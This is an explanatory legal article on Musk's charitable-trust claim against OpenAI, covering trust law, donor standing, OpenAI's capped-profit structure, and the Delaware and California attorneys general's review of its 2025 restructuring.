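# The charitable trust claim over OpenAI's assets in Musk v. OpenAI

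## Charitable trusts, OpenAI's history and Musk's claim

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI, he argued that the nonprofit held this money in charitable trust for its founding mission, and that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, broke that trust by using the nonprofit's assets for the profit of investors and executives. The case, captioned Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

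### What a charitable trust is

A trust separates legal ownership of property from the benefit of it. A person called the settlor hands over property on certain terms to a trustee, who holds legal title and must use the property according to those terms. In a private trust, the terms name the people who benefit, such as a couple's grandchildren, and any of them can sue a careless trustee.

A charitable trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, such as the donor's grandchildren. Its property must go to the relief of poverty, medical research or something else of value to the community, and no private person owns the benefit. A student who hopes for a scholarship from an education trust, for example, has no share in the fund and usually no right to sue over it. American law gives the state attorney general the job of overseeing the trustee on the public's behalf. In California,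 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964. Gonzalez Rogers explained in her January 2026 ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the state's supreme court then allowed suits by trustees and by others with a "special interest" in a trust, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public. Whether a donor can sue under that rule became one of the main disputes in Musk's case.

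OpenAI, Inc. is a nonprofit corporation, like most large American charities, and not a trust of this classic kind. A corporation is a legal person, so it owns its property itself rather than through a trustee. Corporate law governs its directors, and courts generally give them more latitude than they give trustees. Directors can sell assets, start new ventures and, within limits that vary by state, amend the organisation's stated purposes.

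The corporate form also changes what happens to a gift. Money a donor gives a charity for its general work becomes the charity's own. Under the rule Gonzalez Rogers took from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, a gift to an institution creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the institution's general purposes.

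California courts have nonetheless used the language of trusts for charitable corporations too. In Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles (1953), the state's supreme court reasoned that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are held in a charitable trust because of the purposes declared in its founding documents, regardless of whether donors specified a purpose. "Charitable trust" can therefore mean either a trust in the ordinary legal sense or the obligations attached to a charitable corporation's assets, and arguments about OpenAI often switch between the two meanings.

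### Two versions of the theory

Under the narrower version, the restricted-gift claim, Musk donated to OpenAI on conditions, chiefly that it stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. Those conditions would have turned his donations into a trust that he may enforce as its settlor.

The wider version, the charitable-assets claim, does not depend on what Musk said to anyone. A charity must use everything it owns for its stated purpose, whoever paid for it, and that includes software, patents and shares in a subsidiary as well as donated cash.

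A donor with a restricted gift has a personal grievance that a court may hear, but he must prove the restriction, and his claim starts from the money he gave. The charitable-assets claim requires no proof of a bargain and covers the whole enterprise, which investors valued at $157 billion in late 2024, but it belongs to the public. Dana Brakman Reiser, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Fortune (2024), just after Musk first sued, that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring such a suit. She thought the worry about a captured nonprofit was real but was "less sure" that Musk was the person to raise it.

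### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Musk (2024) attached it as an exhibit to *Complaint*, which began his first lawsuit, in a California state court. The third article limits the corporation to charitable or educational purposes, specifically "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The resulting technology is to benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source" it where "applicable". The fifth article irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to these purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. OpenAI has no shareholders or members, and if it dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for public use.

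The certificate is the key document for the charitable-assets claim. It flatly bans private gain, but its promise about open source is weaker because the words "seek to" and "applicable" leave room. It does not mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that the founders hoped to build, and it has no clause against owning a for-profit company. The conditions Musk says he set are stricter than those in the certificate, which is one reason he needed the restricted-gift claim.

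OpenAI announced itself three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, Brockman as chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever as research director. Its stated goal was to advance AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Musk gave money to OpenAI between May 2016 and September 2020. Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The total without rent is about $25 million, enough for five quarterly payments but not the eight due over two full years. This is consistent with Musk's testimony that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017 and stopped the quarterly payments.

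Other accounts give $44 million or $45 million. Both figures come from a table of payments in the complaint that opened the federal case (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). The table totals $44,563,500. Its small, roughly monthly payments add up to about $11.7 million, which is close to the judge's figure for rent. Most of the gap must therefore come from the large transfers of 2016 and early 2017, which total about $32.9 million in Musk's table but some $25 million by the judge's count. She did not explain the difference, but she listed the $38 million among the undisputed facts after both sides had exchanged evidence, so it is the safer number.

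Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. Some of it passed through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI while the new nonprofit waited for its tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. OpenAI would base much of its defence on the use of these intermediaries.

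By 2017 the founders believed that AGI would cost more than donors would give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, though Altman and Brockman assured him that they would keep the nonprofit. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and agreed to continue donating and advising. Over the following years he paid just under $10 million more, all for office space.

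OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It called the arm a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept control through a general partner that it wholly owned. OpenAI warned prospective investors that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to reach it before the nonprofit received any residual share. Musk later called the cap illusory.

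After creating the new company, OpenAI transferred all of the employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed to the company. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from OpenAI's own testimony, as quoted in the ruling on FindLaw. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

Both versions of the theory rely on this transfer more than on any other event. Under the charitable-assets claim, it moved property dedicated to a public purpose into a company with private investors, while under the restricted-gift claim, it removed most of what Musk's donations had paid for from the organisation he had given them to. The transfer was not unlawful on its face, since American charities may own businesses and use them to raise money, and OpenAI presented the new company as a way to raise capital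 "while still serving" its mission. Much depends on what the nonprofit kept in exchange and how much the outside investors could take out first.

Microsoft was by far the largest of those investors. The ruling contains the terms of its three main investments:

| Date | Microsoft put in | Limit on what it could take out | Limit as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 times |
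| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 times |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 times at first |

The three limits total $92 billion on $13 billion invested, before any increase. The limit on the 2023 money grew by a fifth each year, a rate that would double it in about four years, so it restrained Microsoft less the longer Microsoft waited. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024.

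Besides investing money, Microsoft agreed in 2019 to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the for-profit arm. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release the model as open source. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 widened Microsoft's rights to the technology. Musk said he had donated on condition of openness, so for him the licence terms were at least as damaging as the profit terms. In 2025 OpenAI restructured again and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests.

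### How the trust claim entered the lawsuit

Musk added the charitable trust claim later in his litigation. He first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 29 February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court, and based that case on an alleged "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for humanity and would keep its technology open, subject only to safety. He produced no single signed contract and relied on emails and the certificate of incorporation to show the agreement's terms. The five counts were breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim that someone was harmed by relying on a promise), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition and a demand for an accounting.

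None of the five claims was for breach of charitable trust, but the fiduciary-duty claim contained an early form of the idea. In it, Musk cited section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code as the source of a duty to use his contributions for the purposes he had made them for, which is close to a restricted-gift claim. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

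Musk filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024, this time leading with fraud. Its fifteen counts included promissory fraud, racketeering, false advertising and breach of contract. There was still no charitable trust claim, and Microsoft, which he accused of profiting from the alleged scheme, was not yet a defendant. In a filing that Fortune (2024) quoted in October, OpenAI's lawyers mocked the change of plan, describing "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" as "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising". Calderón Gómez, a law professor whom the magazine interviewed, thought Musk would do better to present himself less as a donor and more as a co-founder with a binding document, if he had one.

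The claim for breach of charitable trust first appeared on 14 November 2024, more than eight months after the original suit, as count 20 of 26 in *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has worked for Musk, joined him as a plaintiff, as did his AI company xAI. Microsoft became a defendant, accused among other things of aiding a breach of fiduciary duty to Musk.

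That complaint contained both versions of the theory. The trust count was a restricted-gift claim. It alleged that Musk's contributions "created a charitable trust" and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had to use them under the conditions they had agreed to. Three further counts came closer to the charitable-assets claim. In these, Musk and Zilis sued on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. to recover what its leaders had allegedly taken from the nonprofit. One of the three required California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to be in the case. He had not agreed to join, so they named him as an involuntary party. Even under the trust count, which he brought as a donor, Musk asked for far more than control over his own donations. He wanted the court to cancel any contract with a defendant if the contract conflicted with the nonprofit's charitable purposes, the kind of order an attorney general might seek.

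*Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025), filed on 22 May 2025, dropped Zilis and the counts brought on the nonprofit's behalf. Breach of charitable trust was now the eighteenth of twenty-one counts. From then on, Musk could win only as a donor enforcing the terms of his own gifts.

In October 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers required Musk to choose between two claims, and he gave up implied contract in favour of unjust enrichment, an argument that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. Eight days later OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the trust claim, and that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce". The judge refused on 15 January 2026. AI Law Wiki reports that Musk also dropped his fraud claims in the last days before jury selection. He went to trial against OpenAI on unjust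 enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Neither of his original complaints had included the trust claim.

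## Whether Musk's donations created a trust he could enforce

In 2025 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk and Zilis lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf and dismissed those counts. That left Musk with a trust claim based on his own gifts. He had to prove that his gifts created a trust when OpenAI received them, and persuade the court that a donor, not only the attorney general, may enforce such a trust.

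### The California test

Gonzalez Rogers took her test from City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve, a 1999 California appellate decision. A charitable trust exists if a settlor has shown an intention to create it, there is property for it to hold, and its purpose is charitable. The settlor needs no signed contract and does not have to use the word "trust".

The cash Musk gave was property, although OpenAI denied that it was still his when it arrived. He also counted his time, advice, contacts, reputation and some Tesla cars among his contributions. OpenAI replied that nobody can hold skill or labour in trust, and that the cars had gone to the four employees Musk picked. Gonzalez Rogers did not address these other contributions, and the claim went forward on the cash.

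A charitable purpose was also easy to find, because the Restatement (Third) of Trusts counts the promotion of research as charitable. OpenAI objected that Musk had no purpose of his own and only wished to support what OpenAI already did. The hardest part of the test was his intention to create a trust, which he had no gift agreement to prove.

### The emails of 2015 to 2017

At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. She remarked that this was a lot of money to give "on a handshake".

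Musk instead offered emails, which Gonzalez Rogers reviewed in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 4 March 2025). On 24 June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Musk answered Brockman's account of the organisation's altruistic aims with "Sounds good." A month later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

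These messages show a shared plan that Musk liked, but as the judge described them, he never told anyone in them that his donations depended on it. The June 2015 exchange probably helps him most, because it came before he gave anything and the nonprofit form was part of what he agreed to.

Musk set a condition on further funding in 2017, when the founders were arguing over a for-profit arm. In August, after Zilis told him about a structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed, he told her to encourage them to "go start a company". On 20 September he wrote to the founders: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

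Musk's September ultimatum is the clearest condition in the record, but it came late. According to OpenAI, he had already halted his large quarterly payments in August. The ultimatum could attach terms to the office rent he kept paying, but not to money OpenAI already had, unless it was evidence of an understanding that dated from the start. Musk's wording supports that reading somewhat, since he asked the others to "continue" as a nonprofit. Altman's reply is also ambiguous, because he could be enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure without promising to keep it. OpenAI's lawyers called such remarks "expressions of present feeling".

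In OpenAI's favor, Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had given on condition that nobody would. However, he also insisted during those talks that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations from anyone, and OpenAI said Musk had access to them and never objected. The filings are useful evidence of how OpenAI understood the gifts at the time, though OpenAI, not Musk, prepared them.

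### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit until trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win, that he would suffer irreparable harm without it, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest favoured granting it. Courts in the western states let strength on one factor make up for some weakness on another.

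Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had solicited the money on these terms. She called the emails "highly suggestive", but did not think they alone showed that Musk would probably win. She considered it "debatable" whether they amounted to a trust and called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

The other injunction factors also depended on whether a trust existed. If one did, the judge wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public, and the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She also accepted that harm is irreparable when a nonprofit uses the public's money to fund its own conversion, though she thought Musk's offer that February to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion weakened his claim to such harm. She did not decide whether a trust existed or whether the planned conversion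 would breach one, but she offered a faster trial on the trust claim. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School read the order similarly, saying in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence.

Some lawyers doubted that emails could create a trust Musk could enforce. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, any more than a parent can choose a grown child's career. That is stricter than California trust law, under which the settlor's intention matters and no bargain is needed.

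In May 2025 the judge dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract, because emails exchanged over several years did not add up to one, but she let the trust claim proceed. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected OpenAI's challenge to the trust claim in a single sentence that referred back to a footnote in her March order. At that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Musk did not need new evidence.

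### General purposes or a specific purpose

By October 2025 both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, and OpenAI asked for summary judgment. Its argument about charitable purpose relied on the Third Restatement's distinction between a gift for a hospital's general purposes, which creates no trust, and a gift to the hospital for medical research, which does. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were for general purposes, because the only restrictions his lawyers could identify matched promises in its certificate of incorporation and charter. Every gift to a charity comes with such promises, so if repeating them created a trust, any donor who admired a charity's mission could claim a right to enforce it.

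Musk answered that he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and stay open source. His evidence included his own deposition.

Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk on the law and left the facts for trial. In the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, she found no case law requiring a donor's condition to go beyond the charity's mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though such research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. A condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation remain nonprofit and open-source could also create a trust.

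Gonzalez Rogers's hospital comparison is weaker than she made it sound. A hospital also treats patients, trains nurses and maintains its buildings, so restricting a gift to research rules out most of the ways the hospital could otherwise spend it. OpenAI did AI research and little else. When Musk donated, a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit ruled out almost no ordinary use of the money. Gonzalez Rogers also relied on the breadth of purposes that the Restatement accepts as charitable, but that breadth doesn't determine whether a gift to a corporation forms a trust.

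A better argument for her conclusion is that a condition repeating a charity's current mission can still matter, because directors can change the mission. OpenAI did this in April 2020, when it amended its certificate to replace a promise to "seek to open source" its technology with one to "seek to distribute" it. After a valid amendment, a charity can ordinarily use a general donor's money for its new mission. A donor who had made open source a term of the gift could object, and would also have a firmer promise than the one in the original certificate.

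That argument helps Musk only if he set such a term, and the emails contain less evidence of a term about open source than of one about nonprofit status. His September 2017 ultimatum concerned OpenAI's nonprofit form and did not mention releasing code.

On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached the two terms, and she denied OpenAI summary judgment on the trust claim. She had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so the denial let him take his account to trial without deciding whether it was true. She did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached one or whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI's motion had not raised timeliness against this claim. She also declined to address what she called Musk's "novel, and unsupported" argument that the rule on general gifts applies to members of the public but not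 to a charity's founders.

### Whether a donor may sue

Standing was a separate problem. Even a perfect trust would have been no use to Musk if only the attorney general could enforce it.

*Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* ended the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce charitable trusts in 1964. Three of the college's trustees had sued to stop what they saw as a breach of charitable trust, and a lower court dismissed the case. Justice Traynor let them sue because the attorney general could not watch every charity and he saw no reason to forbid private help. He worried about "harassing litigation", but saw less risk of it from trustees, who are few and whose job is to manage the charity. He also remarked that donors who direct their money to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust. No donor was suing in *Holt*, so the remark did not bind later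 courts.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor sued over its $1 million gift for a professorial chair at UCLA's medical school. The donor wanted the holder of the chair to support basic research in heart and chest surgery, and if UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor complained that UCLA had taken the money and failed to appoint a qualified person. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The court, in an opinion by Justice Vogel, disagreed and let the donor proceed.

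L.B. Research is the closest California precedent for Musk, but the court held that the gift was a contract subject to a condition, not a charitable trust, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* explains. The court's comments on who may enforce a trust therefore carry less weight. UCLA had also accepted written conditions, which Musk never obtained. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on donor suits in California, treats the case as the apparent beginning of a change in the law. It describes a conflict between the concern that attorneys general have too little money to police every gift and the need to protect charities from vexatious suits by small donors.

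Under section 391 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, published in 1959, a person with a special interest could sue to enforce a charitable trust, but a settlor could not sue simply as settlor. Section 94 of the Third Restatement, from 2012, includes settlors among those who can sue. An accompanying comment explains that a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose, and gives society's interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations as one reason for the change.

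OpenAI said no California court had adopted this part of the Third Restatement, and that a federal court must apply existing state law without predicting how it will change. It argued that under Holt, a donor needs a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the property back if the trust fails. Musk had disclaimed any such right. OpenAI quoted a California appeals court decision, Patton v. Sherwood (2007), for the rule that a settlor without a reversionary interest "lacks standing to bring an action to enforce the trust".

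Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts had made the Second Restatement part of state law and now routinely consult the Third as its updated version. She saw no need for the courts to adopt the Third provision by provision. She also pointed out that the donor in L.B. Research had no reversion either, because the money would have gone to another university medical school. She concluded that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest.

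Her answer on L.B. Research is persuasive, but her case for the Third Restatement is less secure. One decision she relied on, Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous (2022), treats the Third Restatement as an update, but the plaintiff was not a settlor and lost on standing, as the law firm Severson noted. She also did not discuss Patton. Her view does not bind California's state courts, which could still reject settlor standing in another case.

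Since her order of March 2025, the judge had consistently doubted whether a trust existed. In that order, she found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for purposes of that motion and refused to dismiss the trust claim for lack of standing. Some readers missed this, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that she had found Musk's standing "uncertain" and would have considered an injunction justified if he clearly had it. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that Musk's chance of winning was "definitely over 75%" if he had standing, but that estimate ignored whether a trust existed, which the judge had called a toss-up.

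The mistake is understandable because the finding appears in a footnote, and in the same order the judge rejected other requests by Musk for lack of standing, including one about self-dealing by OpenAI's directors. The two issues are also connected, since nobody can be the settlor of a trust that does not exist. At that stage, though, she could accept Musk's allegation of a trust when deciding whether he could sue, and then consider how strong his evidence was. The words "for purposes of this motion" allowed OpenAI to raise standing again after discovery, and she ruled on it in January 2026.

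### Money that passed through other charities

Musk's money reached OpenAI through YC.org and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Under his agreements with them, his contributions were irrevocable, and the funds' sponsors had no legal duty to follow his advice. OpenAI argued that he had given up his legal interest in exchange for an immediate tax deduction. The settlors of any trust at OpenAI would have been Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, and nothing showed that they had attached conditions.

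OpenAI's main authority was Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2022. Philip Pinkert sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over fees he considered excessive. He lost because he lacked standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered an injury of his own. The appeals court held that Pinkert had a right to advise on grants but had never reserved a right to advise on the money that went to fees. It did not decide exactly what kind of right a donor keeps in such a fund.

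Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI read Pinkert too broadly. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its charges, whereas Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money. Musk had also used his right to advise, and nobody could identify a time when a sponsor failed to send the money to OpenAI as he asked. She added that the trial judge in Pinkert had distinguished L.B. Research because the UCLA donor had made a restricted gift and Pinkert had not. She wrote that if using an intermediary always destroyed a donor's standing, a large share of charitable trusts would lose much of their enforcement.

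This reasoning does more to show that Musk was injured than that he created a trust. He gave the money unconditionally to donor-advised funds, as tax law required, and the funds owned it when they paid OpenAI. To succeed, he had to show that money he gave without conditions reached OpenAI with conditions attached. He could argue that OpenAI knew the money came from him and accepted it on terms he had discussed with its founders. Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated him as the settlor, but she did not explain how someone who no longer owned the money could set binding terms for its use. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor sue a charity for breach of trust over money that came through such a fund.

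### A Delaware corporation in a California court

OpenAI's last objection concerned section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of a nonprofit corporation's charitable trust. The list includes the corporation, its officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and its lawyers argued that the section covers only nonprofits organised under California law. They relied on the code's definition of "corporation" and on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs how a company runs itself. They added that Musk would not qualify anyway, since he had disclaimed any reversionary interest and abandoned his contract claim.

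Gonzalez Rogers held that the internal affairs doctrine does not apply when another state has a closer connection to the dispute. OpenAI was headquartered and mainly operated in California, where it had built up its charitable assets and allegedly breached its duties. She found that Musk qualified under the statute because of his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest".

The judge did not address the definition of "corporation", which was OpenAI's stronger point. The section also does not list a special interest, and a quasi-contract is a remedy for unfair enrichment where the parties had no actual contract. But she had already found that Musk could sue under the common law of trusts, so his claim did not depend on the statute.

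## The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could rely on the charitable-assets claim, under which OpenAI, Inc. must use everything it owns for the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. They did not need to show that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. They negotiated with OpenAI while Musk's suit was pending, and in October 2025 they allowed a restructuring that he opposed.

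### OpenAI's assets under California and Delaware law

In California the claim starts from the certificate's promise that OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations made this argument to Bonta in its April 2025 *Petition for Attorney General Action*. The petition relies on Pacific Home and another 1953 decision, In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, which treats a charity's assets as if a donor had limited them to its declared purposes.

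The charity must also serve its own purpose, not just any good cause. In Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger (1977), a California appeals court ruled that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. "The issue is not the desirability of the new use", the court wrote. The petitioners applied this rule to OpenAI's April 2020 amendment, which dropped the open-source promise and made the specific purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". They argued that OpenAI could not apply the new purpose to anything it had received or built before the amendment.

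OpenAI's lawyers answered in May with the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They accepted, for the sake of argument, that a trust covered all the assets, but said the nonprofit had exchanged its property in 2019 for a stake in the capped-profit company, at a price based on an independent valuation. They argued that this stake was now the main charitable asset and that nobody had diverted it.

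This is a good answer if the price was fair. A trustee who properly sells trust property for its full value holds the proceeds on the same terms, so the trust can survive the sale. But the lawyers gave no figure for the 2019 valuation and did not address the complaint that OpenAI had changed its purpose.

Delaware gives a charity's directors more discretion than trust law gives trustees. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation largely by the standards of corporate law. A trustee who does business with the trust for personal gain usually commits a breach even if the price is fair. Under corporate law, a director's similar deal with the corporation can stand if independent directors approve it or if it is fair to the corporation.

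But the Delaware court wrote that directors of a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). An action that clearly threatens those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. OpenAI's board could therefore defend a restructuring as a business judgment only if it also served the charity's purpose.

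### What each state can do, and for how long

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She can take a charity to court if its directors fail in their duties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold property in the state, wherever they are incorporated. He can demand their records, question people under oath and sue to protect their assets.

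The two roles overlap. The petitioners proposed that Delaware law govern OpenAI's internal matters, such as bylaws and board meetings, and that California law govern the trust over assets OpenAI had built up in California. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while cooperating with both offices. The two attorneys general coordinated their reviews, so no court had to decide which state's law took priority.

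Bonta also has longer to sue than a donor such as Musk, who had only a few years. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years from the date a claim arises, so the state could sue over the 2019 asset transfer until about 2029.

### Briefs, letters and Musk's appeal to California

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. She disclosed it to Gonzalez Rogers that December in an amicus brief, a filing that lets someone outside a case inform the judge, as Law360 reported in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk's side welcomed the investigation but replied that it came too late and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

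Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, supported Musk's request for an injunction. Its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) argued that stopping the restructuring would benefit the public because the safety of artificial general intelligence was vital. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees offered a brief supporting Musk's opposition to the motions to dismiss. They described control by the nonprofit as "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy. The judge turned the brief down, saying it did not help her decide the motions. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted it to California Attorney General Rob Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure protected the mission.

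Musk also wanted California's support. He and Zilis had named Bonta as an involuntary party, and Bonta asked the court to remove him from the case. They then applied for relator status, which would have allowed them to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which OpenAI's lawyers sent to the judge with a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The refusal did not clear OpenAI, and Bonta continued his own review.

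Two public appeals that April asked for different outcomes. In one, the petitioners wanted Bonta to sue, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. They modeled this on the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund new foundations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases rested on statutes specific to health care and that OpenAI, Inc. was not converting.

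*An Open Letter* argued that no sale price could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. It compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The letter asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring, keep the nonprofit in control and question OpenAI about its reasons. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

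The open letter fits OpenAI's purpose better than the petition does. A charity that sells its hospital can usually pay for medical care elsewhere, but a charity that is supposed to make AGI benefit everyone has few substitutes for controlling a leading AI company.

### The first plan, Musk's bid and the reversal

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and fund work in health care, education and science. Investors had pressed for the change. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company.

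Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who specialise in nonprofit law at UCLA, thought the plan would probably fail in court. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), they explained that a charity must normally show that its purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful before it can redirect its assets. Even then, the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one. They doubted that investors' dislike of the nonprofit's control made OpenAI's purpose impracticable, and they did not consider general grants for health and education a close match.

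In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer at once, but it mattered because a charity that sells its assets must get fair market value (Business Law Today, 2025). Press reports in January had put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. The petitioners described his bid as the minimum value of the charity's assets.

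The bid was imperfect evidence of value. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and might have offered extra to take over or disrupt a rival. His lawyers also said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Still, an offer that high made a $30 billion stake hard to defend, especially because the nonprofit would also have lost control of OpenAI.

OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings later credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Musk's bid was now irrelevant because control would not change hands. The lawyers were right about any premium for control, but the nonprofit would still exchange its financial rights for shares, and someone had to decide how many it should get.

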